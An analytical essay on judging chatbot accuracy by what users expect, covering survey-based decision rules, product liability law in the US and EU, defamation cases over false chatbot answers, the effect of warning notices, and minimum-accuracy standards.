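A survey can show that 40% of a chatbot's users expect more than 90 correct answers out of 100, but deciding whether that is too many requires a judgment about how many disappointed users are acceptable. Under an *expectation standard*, a product is judged by the performance its users are entitled to expect. Courts have long applied one to dangerous products, and judges in defamation cases have recently had to decide how much a reasonable person believes a chatbot. Measured beliefs could inform such decisions, but a bad chatbot would meet a standard based only on those beliefs if everybody knew it was bad.

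### From a distribution to a rule

Suppose a chatbot gets 85% of a set of questions right, and its users estimate how many it would get right out of 100:

| Estimate | Share of users |
|---|---|
| 80 or fewer | 30% |
| 81 to 90 | 30% |
| 91 or more | 40% |

A rule could compare the number of correct answers the chatbot gives with the number its median user expects. She is in the middle band, and if users are spread evenly within each band, she expects 87 correct answers. The chatbot gives her 85, so it roughly meets this rule.

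Under a stricter rule, the chatbot would fail if more than 20% of users expect it to be more accurate than it is. The 40% of users in the top band already exceed that limit, and those who expect 86% to 90% accuracy bring the total to 55%. The chatbot would have to get 95% of its answers right to pass.

Both rules have the same form. Let *A* be the chatbot's accuracy, *F*(*A*) the share of users who expect that accuracy or less, and *q* the share of users the rule allows the chatbot to disappoint:

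$$1 - F(A) \le q$$

The median rule sets *q* at 0.5 and the stricter one sets it at 0.2.

A rule based on the average estimate would be a mistake. If people in the lowest band expect 70 correct answers on average, the average for all users is about 85, and the average belief error is zero. The chatbot would pass even though 40% of its users overestimate it by at least six points. If the lowest band's average then fell to 50, the overall average would fall to 79 and the chatbot would appear to exceed expectations, but the same 40% would still overestimate it.

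The choice of *q* should depend on what mistakes cost. Suppose each extra point of accuracy costs the company *k* per user, and each user loses *h* for every point by which she overestimates the chatbot. If *B* is a user's estimate, the combined cost per user is

$$C(A) = kA + h\,\mathrm{E}[\max(B - A,\, 0)]$$

One more point of accuracy saves *h* for each user who still expects more, so it is worth paying for as long as *h*(1 − *F*(*A*)) is greater than *k*. The cost is lowest where

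$$1 - F(A) = \frac{k}{h}$$

If each point by which a user overestimates accuracy does her five times as much harm as a point of accuracy costs the company, the rule should allow 20% of users to overestimate. The median rule, which allows half, is right only if the harm is twice the cost. That may be true for quiz questions but surely isn't for questions about medicines. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of better answers to people who already expected little, so it sets the required accuracy too low.

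The percentages that have been enough in FTC cases, some as low as 10%, don't determine *q*, because they count people who took a message from an advertisement, while the 40% here may have got their expectations anywhere.

### The consumer-expectations test

American product liability law judges a product's safety partly by what consumers expect. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential legal guide from 1965, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court added a second test, under which a design that meets consumers' expectations is still defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. So a manufacturer in California can't escape liability just because everybody knows its product is dangerous.

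The same court limited the expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). The plaintiff injured her ankles when a wheel of her Camaro broke loose in a collision and crushed the floor. Ordinary drivers have no idea how a car's frame should behave in such a crash, so the court said jurors should have weighed risks and benefits instead. It kept the expectations test for cases that jurors can decide from everyday experience. In those cases, experts generally may not testify about what ordinary consumers expect, because the jurors are consumers themselves. The court said such testimony could be allowed if a product's users are a specialised group.

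That reasoning would make it hard to introduce a population survey in an ordinary California case, though a survey of radiologists about a radiology chatbot might be allowed. Other states apply different versions of the test. For chatbots, relying on jurors' experience seems unwise. A jury of twelve drawn from the users in the example would include, on average, about five people who expected more than 90 correct answers and nearly four who expected 80 or fewer. Jurors could at least learn from a survey how typical their own expectations were.

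EU member states must put the revised directive on defective products into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires, according to a European Parliament summary. Under the Council of the EU's text, courts should ask what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what any particular person is. They should consider the product's purpose, presentation and foreseeable use, and demand more of products such as life-sustaining medical devices.

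The word "entitled" makes this a judgment about what people are owed, so a survey of their predictions can't settle it. A survey could still help establish how people will foreseeably use a product. The Council's text counts misuse as foreseeable use if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as mistakes by someone who loses concentration at a machine. If most users act on a chatbot's answers about doses without checking, a company could hardly call that behaviour unforeseeable.

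The directive would not cover most chatbot errors. It provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A chatbot's answer with the wrong dose could cause one of these harms, but an answer with the wrong voter registration deadline would not. The directive counts software as a product but not information, so courts may have to decide whether a false answer is software or information.

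### How judges have treated warnings

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in the US state of Georgia considered how a reasonable reader would interpret an answer from ChatGPT. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The accusation was made up, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

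The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. According to *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, a defamation claim in Georgia requires a statement that people could reasonably understand as describing actual facts. The court held that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have understood ChatGPT's statement that way. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, that he had seen repeated warnings, and that the lawsuit he had asked about was more recent than ChatGPT's information. Within about 90 minutes, he knew the accusation was false.

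The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. Walters argued that the company was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make up facts. The court replied that this view would make developers liable for every mistake their language models made, however much care they took. Walters had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader, so the case is little guide to what would happen if someone with no experience of ChatGPT's errors believed a false accusation. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) calls the decision's grounds narrow. The warnings were only part of the reason Riehl doubted the answer, and Eric Goldman's blog points out that if warnings were enough by themselves, such lawsuits would be pointless.

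In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge declined to apply *Walters* in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google argued that its accuracy warnings would stop any reasonable person from relying on the answers. The judge refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet know what the warnings said, how prominent they were or who had seen them. The Georgia court had ruled in *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence.

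The Delaware court is assuming for now that Starbuck's allegations are true, and he may still lose. If the case continues, researchers could supply some of the missing evidence by showing randomly chosen people one of the disputed answers, with or without Google's warning, and asking how likely they think the answer is to be true. This would be more informative than judges' guesses about a reasonable reader, although Delaware law doesn't require Starbuck to prove that anybody believed the statements.

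In May, the regional court in Munich had already rejected a similar argument from Google (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI overview, the summary above its search results, had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the linked sources. The court held that the chance to check a statement doesn't normally free its maker from liability. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if users had to open every link.

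That last point is the strongest, because a company can't easily sell a product as a way to save time and then defend it by assuming that customers will redo the work themselves. But the court granted only an interim injunction, and *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that Google plans to appeal. The decision also doesn't show how the judges would have treated a prominent warning. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement rather than as a list of other people's statements.

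In all three cases, the people who complained were the subjects of the false answers, not the users who asked the questions. An expectation standard based on users' beliefs would protect those subjects poorly, because even if most readers doubted an accusation, the few who believed it could do serious harm.

### Whether a notice changes what people believe

The notice "AI can make mistakes" contradicts only the belief that a chatbot never makes any, which few people seem to hold. Only 4% of the raters in Pew's health survey called chatbots "extremely accurate", and some of them probably allowed for an occasional error. Ruth, who expects 80 correct answers out of 100, and a neighbour who expects 98 can both read the notice without learning anything. It might still remind people to check an answer, which would be useful even if their estimates stayed the same.

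More specific information seems to change beliefs somewhat. In the age-estimation experiment by Kovach and colleagues, telling people how often the AI was right reduced the typical error in their estimates of its accuracy by a quarter, but made no meaningful difference to how they used its advice. These participants saw a reminder with every piece of advice, so a vague line at the bottom of a screen would probably do less.

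In Warren and colleagues' study, confidence labels stopped mattering once people found out whether the answer was right. Labels might matter for longer to people who rarely find out.

These results are indirect evidence about the usual chatbot notice. To test it directly, researchers could put the vague and specific warnings from the product-page survey inside the chatbot, and record new users' estimates and how often they checked answers over a month. To satisfy the stricter rule in the example, the notice would have to reduce the share of users who expect more than 85 correct answers from 55% to 20%, and it should do so without making users in the lowest band even more pessimistic.

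### What 299 users endorsed

Researchers can ask people what a chatbot ought to do instead of what they predict it will do. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark that tests how models respond to conflicting information. A model answers a numerical question, such as how many countries there are in Africa. The researchers then tell it that a named website gives a different number and measure how far its answer moves.

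The researchers asked 299 American chatbot users whether they agreed with the three principles behind the benchmark. The sample matched the US population on age and sex. Participants first had to pass two comprehension questions about chatbots that search the web. They rated their agreement with each principle from 1 to 9, then said how they would react if they learned that a chatbot did not follow it. The table shows the share who answered past the midpoint in the direction given.

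| Principle | Agreed | Would trust the chatbot less | Would use it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move further towards a more reliable source | 96% | 83% | 84% |
| Move further towards a claim that is closer to the truth | 93% | 88% | 86% |
| Keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it | 84% | 74% | 76% |

The first row covers only the 144 people in the second of two rounds because the researchers found inconsistent wording in the first version of that example. Agreement was similar in both rounds.

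Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the benchmark measures properties that real users care about, which is supported by the large majority of participants who said they wanted all three. But the properties are hard to reject, because each example told participants which source was reliable or which answer was true, and few people would want a chatbot to prefer the worse one. A chatbot doesn't have that information, so if it becomes more stubborn about its correct answers, it may also become more stubborn about its wrong ones. Nobody asked participants how they would balance the two.

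Endorsement also doesn't establish how well a model must perform. The 13 models in the benchmark did little better than chance at giving more weight to reliable sources. Suppose a newer model moves further towards the more reliable of two sources 60% of the time. Participants' answers imply that this is better than 50%, but they don't establish whether it is good enough. The questions also don't measure what people expect chatbots to do. Ruth could strongly agree that a chatbot should prefer reliable sources and still predict that hers usually won't.

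People who say they would use a chatbot less may not do so. The engineering students who called AI error-prone still used it more than their teaching assistants. To find the level of reliability people would require, researchers could ask how many conflicts out of 100 a chatbot must resolve correctly before a company may sell it for medical questions. They should ask different people to predict its performance, so that neither answer influences the other. A regulator could consider the result but would not have to adopt it.

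### Objections to a standard based on belief

The most serious objection is that the standard is circular. A chatbot that gets 60% of its answers right would satisfy any of these rules if everybody expected 60%. A company could also meet the standard by lowering expectations instead of improving its product. Suppose a campaign of warnings cuts every estimate in the example by ten points. The share of users who expect more than 85 correct answers falls from 55% to 20%, so the chatbot now passes the stricter rule, although it makes as many mistakes as before. The 30% who expected 80 or fewer before the campaign now underestimate it by at least 15 points.

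This result is mostly acceptable for deception, because a company that tells people the truth about its product hasn't deceived them. Writing about the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy, Sayyed similarly notes that adequate disclosure can change what consumers expect and so prevent deception. The result is not acceptable for safety. Under the Council of the EU text, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Belief is therefore a reasonable test of whether a company has misled people, but a poor test of whether its product is good enough.

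Regulators could make expectations harder to manipulate by asking people about the task instead of the brand. They could ask how often any service sold for checking medicine doses should be right, before people see a company's warnings. This would stop one company from lowering its own standard, but it wouldn't stop a whole industry from lowering the standard by disappointing people for years.

Users may also expect something no chatbot can do. Suppose 40% of them think a chatbot can predict next month's exchange rates with 95% accuracy. A court could decide that nobody is entitled to expect this, but a company that encouraged the belief shouldn't be able to defend itself by calling it unrealistic. The company can have the chatbot decline such questions or say clearly that its forecasts are guesses. One excellent chatbot might also raise expectations so much that every other one would count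 as defective. The EU directive addresses this by saying that the arrival of a better product does not by itself make an older one defective.

Measurements of belief also go out of date. Tedone (2026) argues in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that as people come to trust AI more, courts will find it harder to assume that a reasonable user doesn't take its answers as fact. Americans' confidence in information from chatbots rose between 2024 and 2026. If every estimate in the example rose by five points, the share of users expecting more than 85 correct answers would grow from 55% to 70%. The chatbot would then go from roughly meeting the median rule to clearly breaking it, even though its performance hadn't changed.

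This makes some sense, since people who trust a chatbot more will probably check it less. But a developer can't design a product to meet a standard based on a survey that nobody has run yet. A regulator could repeat the survey every year and give companies a fixed period to respond to the results. A court judging an old answer should use the beliefs people held when the chatbot gave it.

### Improve the product, correct the belief or set a minimum

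When users expect more than a chatbot delivers, a company can improve the chatbot or try to correct users' beliefs. A regulator can also set a minimum accuracy that applies whatever users believe.

| Response | What it would take in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the product | Raise accuracy from 85% to 95% | It may be slow or impossible, and better answers may raise expectations again |
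| Correct the belief | Persuade 35 of every 100 users to lower their estimates to 85 or less | Users who know the risk may still be unable to check |
| Set a minimum | Choose a required accuracy for each kind of question | Somebody has to justify the number and keep the test questions secret |

Correcting beliefs is usually the cheapest option, and it suits tasks where users can easily act on the information. A programmer who learns that 15% of a chatbot's code fails can run the tests. But information alone is unlikely to persuade enough people, judging by the modest effect Kovach and colleagues found. It also does little to help someone who asks about a medicine at night and has nobody else to ask.

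A minimum avoids the circularity, because a company can't lower it by disappointing people. It can still take account of what users do. Suppose a regulator decides that no more than one in 200 answers about doses should lead somebody to act on an error. If users act on half of the wrong answers, the chatbot can be wrong 1% of the time, so the minimum accuracy is 99%. If a link to the official dosage guide helped users catch more errors, so that they acted on only a quarter, 98% would be enough. The regulator would need evidence that the link had this effect, and would have to measure it again when the product changed.

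The company could also meet the minimum by declining the questions its chatbot is likely to get wrong. This may be an improvement for questions about doses, provided the chatbot sends people to a pharmacist. But a chatbot that declined half of all general knowledge questions would be of little use, so the rule should limit refusals or at least require the company to publish them.

A chatbot with 85% accuracy and a published score doesn't need to meet a minimum accuracy for pub quizzes, because users who still expect 95% will lose only a few points. But a company shouldn't offer the same chatbot for questions about medicine doses, even if every user knows that 15 answers in 100 are wrong.
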